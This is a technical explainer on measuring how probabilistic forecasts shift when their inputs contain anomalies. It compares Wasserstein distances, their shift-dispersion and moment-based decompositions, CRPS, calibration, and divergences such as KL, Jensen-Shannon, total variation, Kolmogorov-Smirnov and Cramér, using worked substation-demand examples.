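# Measuring how probabilistic forecasts change when their inputs are anomalous

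## Forecast distributions, anomalous inputs and the two things one can measure

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution over future values instead of a single number. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that power-system operators need the spread of possible demand to balance supply against it, and health authorities need the spread of possible case counts to plan hospital capacity. The forecast starts from a recent history of measurements, which may contain a false reading, a gap, or a real event unlike anything before it. Any of these changes the forecast distribution. The size of the change and whether it does any harm need to be measured separately.

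Suppose a substation meter records electricity demand every hour. Demand has stayed between 40 and 60 megawatts for weeks, but three hours ago the meter glitched and logged 400. An operator forecasts the next hour twice with the same model, first with the 400 replaced by the true reading and then with the 400 left in. To keep the arithmetic short, assume each forecast consists of three equally likely values, though a real model would return far more detail. The model returns 48, 50 and 52 megawatts with the true reading, and 50, 56 and 62 with the spike. The spike has raised the forecast and widened its spread.

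Real models react to spikes, but not all in the same way. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which two pretrained models, Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, forecast a plain sine wave with outliers added. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts got worse as the outliers got larger. Chronos forecast well on average but less consistently, because it sometimes predicted another outlier when the history didn't make clear whether outliers were part of the pattern.

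### The forecast as a distribution

*Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) treats a forecaster as a function that takes a history x₁, …, x_T and returns a probability distribution over the next several values. This predictive distribution may describe one future hour or a whole sequence of them. F denotes the clean forecast, which the forecaster gives for the clean input, and G denotes the altered forecast, which the same, unchanged forecaster gives for the anomalous input.

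Two functions describe such a distribution completely. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives for each value x the probability that the outcome is at most x. By convention, it has the same letter as its distribution, so in the substation example F(50) = 2/3. The quantile function F⁻¹ maps a probability level back to a value. In the example, the median F⁻¹(0.5) is 50 megawatts and F⁻¹(0.9) is 52. With the spike left in, these quantiles are 56 and 62.

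In practice forecasts arrive in one of three forms. The models that Besher and colleagues survey under the heading of time series foundation models, which learn from many series and then forecast new ones without further training, include all of them:

- **Parametric.** The model returns the parameters of a known family of curves. Lag-Llama gives the location, scale and degrees of freedom of a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails. Moirai gives a weighted mixture of several families.
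- **Quantiles.** The model returns a list of points on F⁻¹. TiRex gives nine, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and Chronos-2 gives 21.
- **Samples.** The model returns simulated futures, as Sundial and the original Chronos do.

The form of a forecast limits what one can learn about an anomaly's effect. If a spike thickens only the upper tail beyond the 90% level, nine quantiles that stop at 90% won't show it. A single bell curve can't have two peaks, even if the history strongly suggests two possible futures. A separate distribution for each hour doesn't show whether a high first hour tends to go with a high second one. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that infinitely many joint distributions share the same hourly distributions. Sampled paths can be converted to the other forms without extra assumptions, but the reverse conversion requires an assumption about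 how the hours depend on each other. Two-thirds of the foundation models in the paper's survey gave only parametric or single-number forecasts. For a single-number forecast, F and G are each a single point.

### Kinds of anomaly

The 400-megawatt reading is an isolated outlier, one value far from its neighbours. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) tests models on outliers of this kind. The models receive 96 hours of history, and the spike fault changes one hour in each affected channel by up to 7.5 standard deviations.

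A burst lasts for several hours. *Contrastive Time-Series Forecasting with Anomalies* (Ekstrand, Taghiyarrenani and Nowaczyk, 2025) adds one to its series with the curve a(t) = A·t·exp(−B·t^C)/Z, which rises and then decays, a shape taken from a real anomalous event. A level shift moves the readings to a new level and keeps them there, as when a technician recalibrates a meter wrongly or a factory joins the network.

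Windmann and colleagues simulate missing blocks by deleting up to half of the history in all channels at once. They also test a stuck sensor, which keeps repeating its last valid reading. That fault is arguably worse, because each reading looks plausible on its own.

A deliberate perturbation differs from all of these in origin, because someone chooses it to do damage. In one set-up of Yoon and colleagues, the attacker may add to the history any vector δ whose size stays below a limit η, and picks the one that moves the expected forecast furthest. In another, the attacker appends a single false observation, equal to the true next value multiplied by 1 + ρ.

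Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, think tests of this general kind miss most of what goes wrong in deployed systems. Their first complaint is that noise added independently to each hour has no onset, peak or decay. Their second is that it doesn't represent cases where every series looks normal by itself but the relation between them has broken down. The first complaint applies less to the burst curve of Ekstrand and colleagues, which has an onset and a decay. The second applies to every single-series anomaly above.

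### Whether the future changes too

For judging a forecast, the shape of an anomaly matters less than what happens after it. Ekstrand and colleagues write a history and its future as a pair (x, y), and the anomalous version as (x′, y′). In an input-only anomaly, such as a logging error, the history is anomalous but the future is unaffected, so y′ = y. In an input-output anomaly, such as the long-lasting change in demand during the COVID-19 pandemic, the cause is still present when the forecast period begins, so y′ differs from y.

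An input-only anomaly can be a true reading. Ekstrand and colleagues mention a surge in energy use on a cold night, which is real but input-only if it ends before the forecast period starts. One episode can also include both kinds of anomaly. According to Zhao and colleagues, Winter Storm Uri, which struck Texas in February 2021, brought record heating demand and correlated sensor outages, so the history contained both a true change and false readings.

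Windmann and colleagues restrict their benchmark to faults that affect only the input, so they can score forecasts from the clean and the corrupted history against the same target. Any change in error must then come from the fault.

If a model could detect that a reading was false, an input-only anomaly should leave its forecast unchanged, so that G equals F. The history alone is often not enough to determine this, and a missing block leaves the model with less information, so some widening of the forecast is reasonable. For an input-output anomaly, a good forecast should change.

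### How far it moved, and whether it got worse

The forecast shift measures how far the forecast moved, and it depends only on F and G. It is a distance between the two distributions, such as a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move, at minimum, to turn F into G. Yoon and colleagues base their definition of robustness on this distance. A forecaster is robust at a given history if, whenever the change to the input is smaller than η, the Wasserstein distance between the two forecasts stays below ε at every future step. The definition doesn't involve the outcome, so an operator could compute the shift as soon as both forecasts are available.

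Measuring F requires the clean input, which is not always available. An experimenter who inserts a spike still has the original history, but an operator who finds one in the logs has to estimate what the reading should have been, and F is then only as accurate as that estimate. For the pandemic, the clean input would be a record of the world without it, which nobody has.

Whether the forecast got worse is a question about outcomes. The usual score for a whole distribution is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976. For a forecast with CDF F and an outcome y,

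CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 when x is below the outcome y and 1 otherwise. It is the CDF of a perfect forecast, which puts all its probability on y. The score integrates the squared difference between this CDF and the actual forecast's CDF over x, so lower is better.

Suppose demand at the substation turns out to be 51 megawatts. Between 48 and 50, the clean CDF is 1/3 and the step is 0, which contributes 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22. From 50 to 51, the gap is 2/3, which contributes (2/3)² = 0.44. From 51 to 52, the step is 1 and the gap is 1/3, which contributes (1/3)² = 0.11. The total is 0.78 megawatts. The same sum for G is 3.00, so the spike made the forecast worse. Now suppose demand had been 60 megawatts instead, because a cold front arrived early.

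| Outcome (MW) | CRPS of F | CRPS of G |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.78 | 3.00 |
| 60 | 9.11 | 2.67 |

F and G are the same in both rows, so any distance between them is also the same. But in the second row, the faulty reading happened to improve the forecast.

The score can also be written in two other forms, one for samples and one for quantiles. For samples, CRPS equals the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. For a single-number forecast, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error. For quantile forecasts, one averages a penalty over the available levels, as *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) sets out. At level α with forecast quantile q, the penalty is 2(1{y ≤ q} − α)(q − y).

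The score on a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast is, as the table shows, so people average scores over many outcomes. CRPS is suited to averaging because it is strictly proper, meaning that if outcomes follow a distribution Q, forecasting Q gives a lower expected score than any other forecast. A forecaster therefore can't gain on average by overstating or understating its uncertainty.

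Measuring calibration also requires many outcomes. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that demand exceeds the forecast's 90% quantile in about one hour out of ten. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration is a joint property of the forecasts and the events. Sharpness, meaning how concentrated the distributions are, is a property of the forecasts alone. A common way to check calibration is to compute each outcome's position F(y) in that hour's forecast distribution and see whether the positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster at both ends, the forecasts are too narrow. Good calibration over a whole year is very weak evidence of good calibration in the few hours after a sensor fault. Measuring calibration in those hours requires outcomes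 collected specifically after anomalous histories.

One of the simulated forecasters of Gneiting and colleagues shows why neither a small forecast shift nor good calibration is enough by itself. At each step, a number μ comes from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome then comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. It passes the evenness check. Because it doesn't use the current state, its forecast shift would always be zero when that state was anomalous. Its forecasts are still poor, with an average CRPS of about 0.80 by the formula, against 0.56 for a forecaster that uses μ.

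### Two meanings of "distributional shift"

"Distributional shift" can mean a change in the model's output, from F to G, but in machine learning it more often means a change in the data. Within data shift, *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) separates covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes, from concept shift, in which the relation between input and outcome changes. Data shift and output shift are easy to confuse because researchers measure both with Wasserstein distances.

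Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, show that the size of a shift in the data may be a poor guide to forecast error. They computed the Wasserstein distance between raw traffic readings from different conditions, such as weekdays and weekends, and measured the error of two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM. Across all nine combinations of dataset and shift, none of the error measures they tried rose reliably with the distance. In one dataset of traffic flow, for example, weekends had the smallest distance of the three shifts tested, 55 vehicles per 15 minutes, and the error of Chronos-2 rose by 29%. Off-peak hours had the largest distance, 142, and the model's error fell by 34%. That fall was partly due to lighter traffic, and relative to the flow the error rose by 63%. The evidence is limited to traffic data and these two models.

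Both models rescale each history by its own mean and standard deviation before forecasting and undo the rescaling afterwards, so adding b to every reading in the history also adds b to the forecast. The distance between the old and new readings is then |b|, as is the distance between F and G, whatever caused the change. If the cause is a new factory drawing a constant load, future demand also rises by b and the forecast error stays the same. If the cause is a miscalibrated meter, true demand doesn't change, and the whole forecast is |b| megawatts away from where it would be with correct readings.

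## Wasserstein distances between two forecasts

*The Wasserstein Distance for Mortality Comparisons* (Sauerberg, 2026) describes the usual way to picture a Wasserstein distance, which treats each distribution as a pile of dirt. The distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of dirt moved times how far it travels. Gaspard Monge first posed the problem of finding this minimum in 1781.

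The two substation forecasts each assign probability one third to each of three values, which are 48, 50 and 52 megawatts in F and 50, 56 and 62 megawatts in G. Moving the probability in order, from 48 to 50, from 50 to 56 and from 52 to 62, shifts it by 2, 6 and 10 megawatts, an average of 6. Moving it from 48 to 62, from 50 to 56 and from 52 to 50 gives a higher average of 7.33. No arrangement averages less than 6, so W1 is 6 megawatts.

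The general definition, as Narukawa, Guichard and Takata (2026), in *Uncertainty Importance Evaluation in Probabilistic Risk Assessment Using Wasserstein Distance*, state it, replaces the lumps with a transport plan π. A plan is a joint distribution of pairs (x, y) in which x follows F and y follows G, so it specifies how much probability travels from each x to each y. The distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan:

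W_p(F, G) = ( inf over π of ∫ |x − y|^p dπ(x, y) )^(1/p).

W2 is the square root of the smallest possible mean squared distance, so it is also in megawatts. Moving the lumps in order gives a mean squared distance of (4 + 36 + 100)/3 = 46.7, so W2 is 6.83. Since both forecasts have a lump at 50, one could instead leave that lump alone and move 48 to 56 and 52 to 62. This plan also averages 6 megawatts, so it gives the same W1, but its mean squared distance is higher, at 54.7, because squaring gives more weight to long moves.

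Some authors define W2 without the square root. From here on, W2 includes the root, and "squared W2" means the version without it.

### Quantile gaps and areas

When the forecast concerns a single future value, nobody has to search through plans, because moving the mass in order is always optimal. The lowest 1% of F goes to the lowest 1% of G, the next 1% to the next, and so on. The distance then depends only on the quantile functions:

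W_p(F, G) = ( ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^p du )^(1/p).

For p = 1, the Wasserstein distance (W1) is the average absolute gap between the two forecasts' quantiles. Yoon and colleagues give this as one reason for choosing W1, since forecasters often report quantiles anyway.

W1 is also the area between the two cumulative distribution functions, ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx. The two integrals measure the same region, one by slicing it horizontally and the other vertically. In the substation example, the CDFs differ by 1/3 from 48 to 52 megawatts, by 2/3 from 52 to 56, and by 1/3 from 56 to 62. The area is 4/3 + 8/3 + 6/3 = 6 megawatts, as before.

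The mean of the forecast also rose by 6 megawatts, from 50 to 56. This isn't a coincidence. Sauerberg proves that W1 equals the difference in means whenever the CDFs don't cross, and the spike lowered the CDF or left it unchanged at every value. When the curves do cross, F is higher in some places and G in others. The difference in means lets those areas cancel, while W1 adds them up, so

W1 = |difference in means| + 2 × (the smaller of the two areas).

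Sauerberg's data are ages at death, whose mean is life expectancy. In 1849, life expectancy in Iceland and in England and Wales differed by only 0.02 years, but W1 between the two distributions was 6.20 years. Mortality in Iceland was far higher among infants and young children and lower from mid-life on, so the cumulative distributions crossed. Comparing only the means of the forecasts before and after an anomaly could miss this kind of change.

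### What W1 guarantees about expected costs

W1 has another form, which mathematicians call the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual. Take any function h of the outcome whose slope never exceeds 1, in the sense that |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ |x − y|. Compute its expected value under each forecast. W1 is the largest difference that any such function can produce:

W1(F, G) = sup over h of ( E_G[h(Y)] − E_F[h(Y)] ).

Moving a bit of probability by d megawatts changes h by at most d, so the expectation can't change by more than the total transport cost. It is harder to prove that some function reaches this bound. For the substation forecasts, that function is h(y) = y, whose expectation rises by exactly 6.

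When a user's cost depends on the outcome, the dual form limits how much a change in the forecast can change the expected cost. Suppose the operator has contracted for 55 megawatts and buys anything above that at $100 per megawatt for the hour. The cost changes by at most $100 per megawatt of demand, so the spike can't have changed the expected cost by more than 100 × 6 = $600. The expected cost actually rose from zero under F to $267 under G. The bound is loose here, but it holds for every cost function with the same limit on its slope, so one can compute it without knowing which users will rely on the forecast. Yoon and colleagues reason similarly about an attacker who may choose which statistic of the forecast to distort.

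The guarantee covers only the costs that the forecasts predict, and the real cost depends on actual demand. The guarantee also fails for a cost that jumps at a threshold. Suppose the operator pays a fixed fine whenever demand exceeds 55 megawatts, and an anomaly moves a very narrow forecast from 54.9 to 55.1 megawatts. W1 is only 0.2 megawatts, but the predicted probability of a fine goes from 0 to 1. For a cost like this, it's better to directly compare the probabilities of exceeding the threshold.

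### Three pairs of normal forecasts

For normal distributions, the quantile formula becomes very simple. The quantile function of a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is μ + σz, where z is the matching quantile of the standard normal. The gap between two such forecasts is therefore (μ_G − μ_F) + (σ_G − σ_F)z. Squaring the gap and averaging over all levels removes the cross term, because z averages to zero, and leaves

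W2² = (μ_F − μ_G)² + (σ_F − σ_G)².

W1 is the average absolute value of the same gap. If only the mean changes, W1 is the size of that change. If only the standard deviation changes, W1 is the size of that change times 0.798, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable.

Three pairs of forecasts are useful test cases for any distance between forecasts. In each pair, the clean forecast is the standard normal, F = N(0, 1), where the second number is the variance.

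| Pair | Altered forecast G | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mean moved to 1 | N(1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: standard deviation doubled | N(0, 4) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| C: mean moved to 10 | N(10, 1) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Pair C is ten times as far apart as pair A by either measure, as it should be, since its mean moved ten times as far. It is more troubling that W2 is 1 for both pair A, where the forecaster is as confident as before about a different value, and pair B, where it is half as precise about the same value. W1 separates these two pairs only because of the standard deviation chosen for pair B. If it were 2.25 instead of 2, W1 would be 1.00 for both.

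W1 and W2 alone also cannot distinguish a forecaster that doubles its uncertainty after a sensor fault from one that loses all of it. In pair B, each quantile z moves to 2z. If the anomaly instead made the forecaster completely certain, G would put all its probability on 0, and each z would move to 0. Each quantile moves by |z| in both cases, so W1 is again 0.80 and W2 is again 1.

### Separating shift from dispersion

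In *Shift-Dispersion Decompositions of Wasserstein and Cramér Distances*, Resin, Wolffram and colleagues (2024) split the Wasserstein distance between two distributions into four parts: a shift up, a shift down, an increase in dispersion and a decrease in dispersion. The method works for any two distributions on the real line, and they have applied it to climate models and inflation surveys.

The method compares central intervals. The central interval of a forecast at coverage α runs from its (1 − α)/2 quantile to its (1 + α)/2 quantile, so at α = 0.5 it contains the middle half of the probability. At α = 0 it shrinks to the median, and as α approaches 1 it takes in the whole distribution. Every quantile is an end of exactly one central interval, which means one can compute W1 by going through the intervals instead of the quantiles. At each coverage, let l be the distance that the lower end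 moves from F to G, and u the distance that the upper end moves, with upward movement positive. Then

W1 = ½ ∫₀¹ ( |l| + |u| ) dα.

The next step is to split |l| + |u| at each coverage.

1. **Dispersion** is |u − l|, the change in the width of the interval. It counts as an increase if G's interval is wider and as a decrease if it is narrower.
2. **Shift** is whatever remains. If both ends moved in the same direction, this is twice the smaller of the two movements. If they moved in opposite directions, one interval lies inside the other and the shift is zero.

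Averaging each part over all coverages and halving it gives components that add up exactly to W1.

In pair A, the middle half of the clean forecast runs from −0.67 to 0.67, and that of the altered forecast from 0.33 to 1.67. Both ends have moved up by 1 and the width is the same. This holds at every coverage, so the whole distance of 1.00 is upward shift. In pair B the middle half widens to run from −1.35 to 1.35. The lower end moves down by as much as the upper end moves up, so there is no shift at this or any other coverage, and all 0.80 is increased dispersion. For the forecast that collapsed to a single point, all 0.80 would be decreased dispersion. (Resin and colleagues describe the first distribution relative to the second, so to get these signs from their formulas one has to enter the altered forecast first.)

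Most anomalies will cause both shift and dispersion. For coverages below 1/3, the central interval of each substation forecast is just its median, which moves from 50 to 56 megawatts, so the change is all shift. Above 1/3, the interval from 48 to 52 becomes the interval from 50 to 62. Its ends rise by 2 and 10, giving 8 of dispersion and 4 of shift. Averaging these amounts over all coverages and halving them splits the 6-megawatt distance into 3.33 of shift and 2.67 of dispersion.

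| Change in the forecast | W1 | Shift up | Dispersion increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pair B | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Both at once, G = N(1, 4) | 1.17 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Substation (MW) | 6.00 | 3.33 | 2.67 |

In the third row, the mean has moved by 1, as in pair A, but the shift component is only 0.37. Widening pushes the lower quantiles down while the move pulls them up, so the two changes partly cancel, and adding the move to pair B raises the transport cost by only 0.37. The shift component is a share of that transport cost. Anyone who wants to know how far the centre of the forecast moved should also report the change in the median or mean.

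#### Why this split and no other

Resin and colleagues prove that their division of W1 into four parts is the only one that meets four conditions for forecasts from the same location-scale family, where each forecast is a shifted and stretched copy of one basic shape. The proof requires each forecast to have a single median.

- Exchanging the two forecasts turns increases into decreases and leaves the amounts alone.
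- Sliding one forecast along the axis doesn't change the dispersion components.
- The component for increased dispersion is positive exactly when G has the larger scale.
- The component for upward shift is positive exactly when G has the higher median.

The proof starts by sliding F until its median matches G's. Neither forecast is now higher than the other, so both shift components must be zero and the remaining distance is all dispersion. Sliding doesn't affect dispersion, so the dispersion was the same before the slide. The rest of the original distance must be shift, and the medians determine its direction, so the decomposition is unique.

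The normal distributions in the table all belong to one such family, and so do the two substation forecasts, since G is F stretched by a factor of three and shifted. The shape doesn't need to be symmetric. Resin and colleagues assume symmetry only for their corresponding result about the Cramér distance, which is like W1 but squares the gap between the CDFs.

Outside these families, the components still sum to the distance but are harder to interpret. Resin and colleagues compare a uniform distribution between −1.6 and 1.6 with a standard normal. The uniform distribution's central intervals are wider at some coverage levels and narrower at others, so the distance includes both an increase in dispersion of 0.065 and a decrease of 0.063. They also construct two skewed distributions that are mirror images of each other and have central intervals of the same width at every coverage level. The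 distance between them consists of 0.25 of upward shift and 0.25 of downward shift. The method has no component for a change of shape, so if a forecast becomes skewed or develops a second peak, the change appears as some mixture of shift and dispersion.

### Splitting squared W2 into mean, spread and shape

An older approach does have a term for shape. It starts from summary statistics, and it applies only to squared W2. *Basic statistics for probabilistic symbolic variables* (2011) gives it in this form:

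W2² = (μ_F − μ_G)² + (σ_F − σ_G)² + 2σ_Fσ_G(1 − ρ).

The three terms measure differences in location, size and shape. The shape term contains ρ, the correlation between the two quantile functions across probability levels. Chen, King and Yu (2026), in *Taylor Diagram and Wasserstein Distance for Model Evaluation*, prove the formula for forecasts with equal means by expanding the squared difference between the quantile functions. The average squared quantile of a centred forecast is its variance, so the squared terms give σ_F² + σ_G², and the cross term is −2σ_Fσ_Gρ. Restoring the means adds the location term. If one forecast is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, their quantiles plotted against each other form a straight line, so ρ is 1 and the shape term is zero. The formula for normal distributions is a special case of this.

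The distance is then due entirely to location in pair A and entirely to size in pair B, so this split also distinguishes the two pairs. It also isolates differences in shape. In *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation*, Yang and Chen (2026) drew one sample from a gamma distribution, which is skewed to the right, and another from a normal distribution with the same mean of 4 and standard deviation of 2. W2 between the samples was 0.46, nearly all of it due to shape.

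Yang and Chen plot such comparisons on a diagram. The vertical axis shows the difference in means, and the horizontal axis shows W2 after centring both distributions, with a plus sign if the model's distribution is wider than the reference and a minus sign if it is narrower. The distance from the origin is W2 between the original distributions. The diagram would be useful for showing many forecast shifts at once, but they point out that when the standard deviations are exactly equal, the sign is zero, so the horizontal coordinate is zero whatever the centred W2 is. The 0.46 appeared on their plot only because random sampling had made one standard deviation slightly smaller than the other.

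The horizontal axis of that diagram merges size and shape, as do the measures Narukawa and colleagues designed for risk assessment. To find which uncertain input to a risk model matters most, they fix one input at a time and use W2 to measure how far the distribution of the model's output moves, averaged over the input's possible values. They then split squared W2 into a "bias" component, the squared change in the mean, and a "variance" component, which is everything else.

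Narukawa and colleagues tried the measures on changes to a standard normal distribution. Moving the mean to 0.7 produced only bias, and raising the standard deviation to 1.8 produced almost only variance. But the variance component also dominated when they moved 1% of the probability far into the upper tail, and when they added a small second peak. The label "variance" is therefore misleading on its own, and they warn that the component covers both spread and shape. A large variance component after a sensor fault wouldn't show that the forecaster had become less certain, because the component is a square and could equally come from a forecast that had narrowed.

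Sauerberg applied both splits to the same pairs of populations, which makes it possible to see how much the choice matters.

| Populations | W1: shift | W1: dispersion | W2²: location | W2²: size | W2²: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, Japan and US, 2019 | 3.44 | 2.39 | 34.07 | 8.54 | 2.01 |
| England and Wales and Iceland, 1849 | 0.27 | 5.93 | 0.00 | 29.76 | 34.43 |

The W1 columns are in years and the W2² columns in squared years, so only the shares are comparable. For 1849, the interval method attributes almost all of the distance to dispersion. The moment-based method attributes more than half of the squared distance to shape, which makes sense for a population that lost many small children and then had lower mortality later in life. For Japan and the United States, both methods attribute most of the distance to position, but the share is 59% with the interval method and 76%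 with the moment-based method. The interval method counts the other 41% of W1 as dispersion, even though the two curves never cross and W1 is therefore exactly the gap in life expectancy.

The interval split of W1 seems the better default for studying anomalies because it keeps the direction of each change and uses the forecast's units. The moment-based split is worth adding when a forecaster can return skewed or two-peaked distributions.

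### How the order changes the weight of spread

Raising the order p gives more weight to the quantiles that move furthest. When a forecast shifts without changing shape, all quantiles move equally, so pair A has a distance of 1 at every order. When a forecast widens, the outer quantiles move furthest, so the distance for pair B rises from 0.80 at order 1 to 1.00 at order 2 and 1.17 at order 3. Doubling the standard deviation is therefore a smaller change than moving the mean by 1 under W1, but a larger one under W3.

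Resin and colleagues prove a general version of this by extending their interval split to the p-th power of the distance. For symmetric distributions, the dispersion share never falls as p rises. In the substation example it is 44% at order 1, 69% at order 2 and 81% at order 3. The result can fail without symmetry. In one of their counterexamples, the clean forecast has a quarter of its probability at −1 and the rest at 0, and the altered forecast is the same shape stretched by 1.8 and moved up by 0.5. The dispersion share falls from 44% at order 1 to 40% at order 2 and 38% at order 3.

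The interval method attributes 69% of the squared distance to dispersion, but the moment-based split attributes only 23% to size. They differ because they treat the cross term differently. The ends of the outer substation interval rise by 2 and 10 megawatts, so the interval moves up by 6 and widens by 4 on each side. The interval method squares the two rises, giving 4 and 100, and counts the whole difference of 96 as dispersion. That difference is 4 × 6 × 4, so it depends on the move as well as the widening. If the forecast had widened by the same amount around 50 megawatts without moving, the dispersion component of squared W2 would have been 10.7 instead of 32. For W1 it would have been 2.67 in both cases. Sliding a forecast can therefore change its dispersion component at any order above 1. This breaks the second condition in the uniqueness proof, and Resin and colleagues have no uniqueness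 result for those orders.

The order matters most for rare, extreme values. Narukawa and colleagues moved 1% of a standard normal forecast up by 5 standard deviations. The CDFs don't cross, so W1 equals the change in the mean, 0.05, which is also its value when the entire forecast shifts up by 0.05. W2 is 0.05 for the shift of the entire forecast but at least 0.13 for the tail shift, from the location and size terms alone. An operator who worries about a small chance of very high demand therefore has reason to look at W2 as well, even though the guarantee about expected costs is tightest for W1.

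## Other distances between forecasts and what each one notices

Comparing a model's predictions with and without a suspect data point is an old idea in regression analysis. Johnson and Geisser (1983), in *A Predictive View of the Detection and Characterization of Influential Observations*, left out an observation, computed the predictive distribution again, and measured how much it had changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which for forecasts with densities f and g is

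KL(F‖G) = ∫ f(x) log( f(x) / g(x) ) dx.

The log ratio is positive at values more likely under F than under G, and negative at values less likely under F. KL averages this ratio, weighting each value by its probability under F, and is zero only when the two forecasts are the same.

Lavine (1987), in *Local Predictive Influence*, adjusted the weights of observations slightly instead of deleting them. His data came from an observer who had estimated the sizes of snow goose flocks by eye, with photographs supplying the true sizes. In an earlier analysis of the regression coefficients, the flock estimated at 500 birds had been the most influential. Lavine found that its influence depended on which new flock was being predicted. The prediction for a flock estimated at 30 birds changed most when the weights of the observations at 250 and 500 moved in the same direction, while the prediction for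 a flock estimated at 300 changed most when they moved in opposite directions. Lavine thought that moving the weights in the same direction might mainly affect the spread of the prediction, and moving them in opposite directions its location. KL alone couldn't confirm this, because it combines both effects into one number.

*Assessing the predictive influence of cases in a state space process* (Cavanaugh and Johnson, 1999) extended the method to time series models with hidden states. KL is still a typical choice for this purpose, according to *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025). These diagnostics delete or reweight an observation and redo the analysis, whereas a forecast shift keeps the model fixed and changes its input. Both then compare two predictive distributions.

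### Comparing probabilities value by value

For two normal forecasts, KL has a simple formula:

KL(F‖G) = log(σ_G/σ_F) + (σ_F² + (μ_F − μ_G)²)/(2σ_G²) − ½.

If two normal forecasts differ only in their means, the KL divergence between them is half the square of the difference in standard deviations. A shift of 1 megawatt gives a KL of 0.5 when both forecasts have a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, 50 when both have 0.1 megawatts, and 0.005 when both have 10 megawatts. W1 is 1 megawatt in all three cases. Because KL measures the shift relative to the forecaster's uncertainty, it can be very large for a sharp forecast even when the shift is too small to matter to any user.

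KL also depends on which forecast comes first. In pair B, where the standard deviation doubles, KL(F‖G) is 0.32 and KL(G‖F) is 0.81. Since KL(F‖G) averages over the values that F predicts, it becomes large when G gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under F. If the anomaly had halved the standard deviation, KL(F‖G) would have been 0.81. This makes KL(F‖G) the better direction for detecting false confidence after an anomaly.

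KL(F‖G) is infinite if G gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under F. This happens in the substation example, because F puts a third of its probability on 48 megawatts and G puts none there. KL(G‖F) is also infinite, because G puts some probability on 56 and 62 megawatts and F puts none on either.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each forecast with an even mixture of the two, M = (F + G)/2:

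JS(F, G) = ½ KL(F‖M) + ½ KL(G‖M).

The mixture of the two forecasts gives positive probability to every outcome that either forecast does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. For the substation it is 0.46.

Total variation is half the area between the two densities, ½ ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx. It is the share of probability one would have to reassign to turn F into G. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities the two forecasts give to any single event. The substation forecasts have only the value 50 in common, so their total variation distance is 2/3.

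All of these are φ-divergences, which average a convex function φ of the density ratio g/f. Plummer shows that after a small change in an observation's weight, all φ-divergences with a smooth φ agree up to a constant factor. Total variation is an exception because its φ has a kink where the densities are equal. For small changes, Jensen–Shannon should be about a quarter of KL. This nearly holds in pair A, where Jensen–Shannon is 0.11 and KL is 0.50, but not in pair C, where the change is large and the values are 0.69 and 50. The choice of φ-divergence therefore matters mostly for large changes, which a 400-megawatt spike can easily cause.

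None of the distances in this family accounts for how far apart two outcomes are. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, object that KL can't reward a model that "gets it almost right". If the highest value in the substation's altered forecast were 620 megawatts instead of 62, total variation would still be 2/3 and Jensen–Shannon 0.46, but W1 would rise from 6 to 192 megawatts.

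### Comparing cumulative distributions

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the two CDFs, max |F(x) − G(x)|, which is also the largest change in the probability of exceeding any threshold. If exceeding a threshold incurs a fixed fine, the expected cost can change by at most the fine times this distance, whatever the threshold is. W1 can't bound that change. The distance between the two substation forecasts is 2/3, and the change in expected cost reaches its limit at a threshold of 55 megawatts, where the probability of exceeding the threshold rises from zero to 2/3.

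Widening has less effect on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance than on total variation. In pair B, the probability of landing within 1.36 of the centre falls from 0.83 to 0.50, which gives a total variation of 0.32. Half of the lost probability moves to each side. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares the probabilities of falling below a single threshold, so it includes only one of those halves and equals 0.16.

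The Cramér distance uses the gap at every value instead of only the largest one, and squares it:

CD(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

The CRPS is the same integral with the outcome's step function in place of G. Like W1, the Cramér distance is in megawatts and accounts for how far apart outcomes are. For the substation, the distance is 4 × (1/3)² + 4 × (2/3)² + 6 × (1/3)² = 2.89 megawatts.

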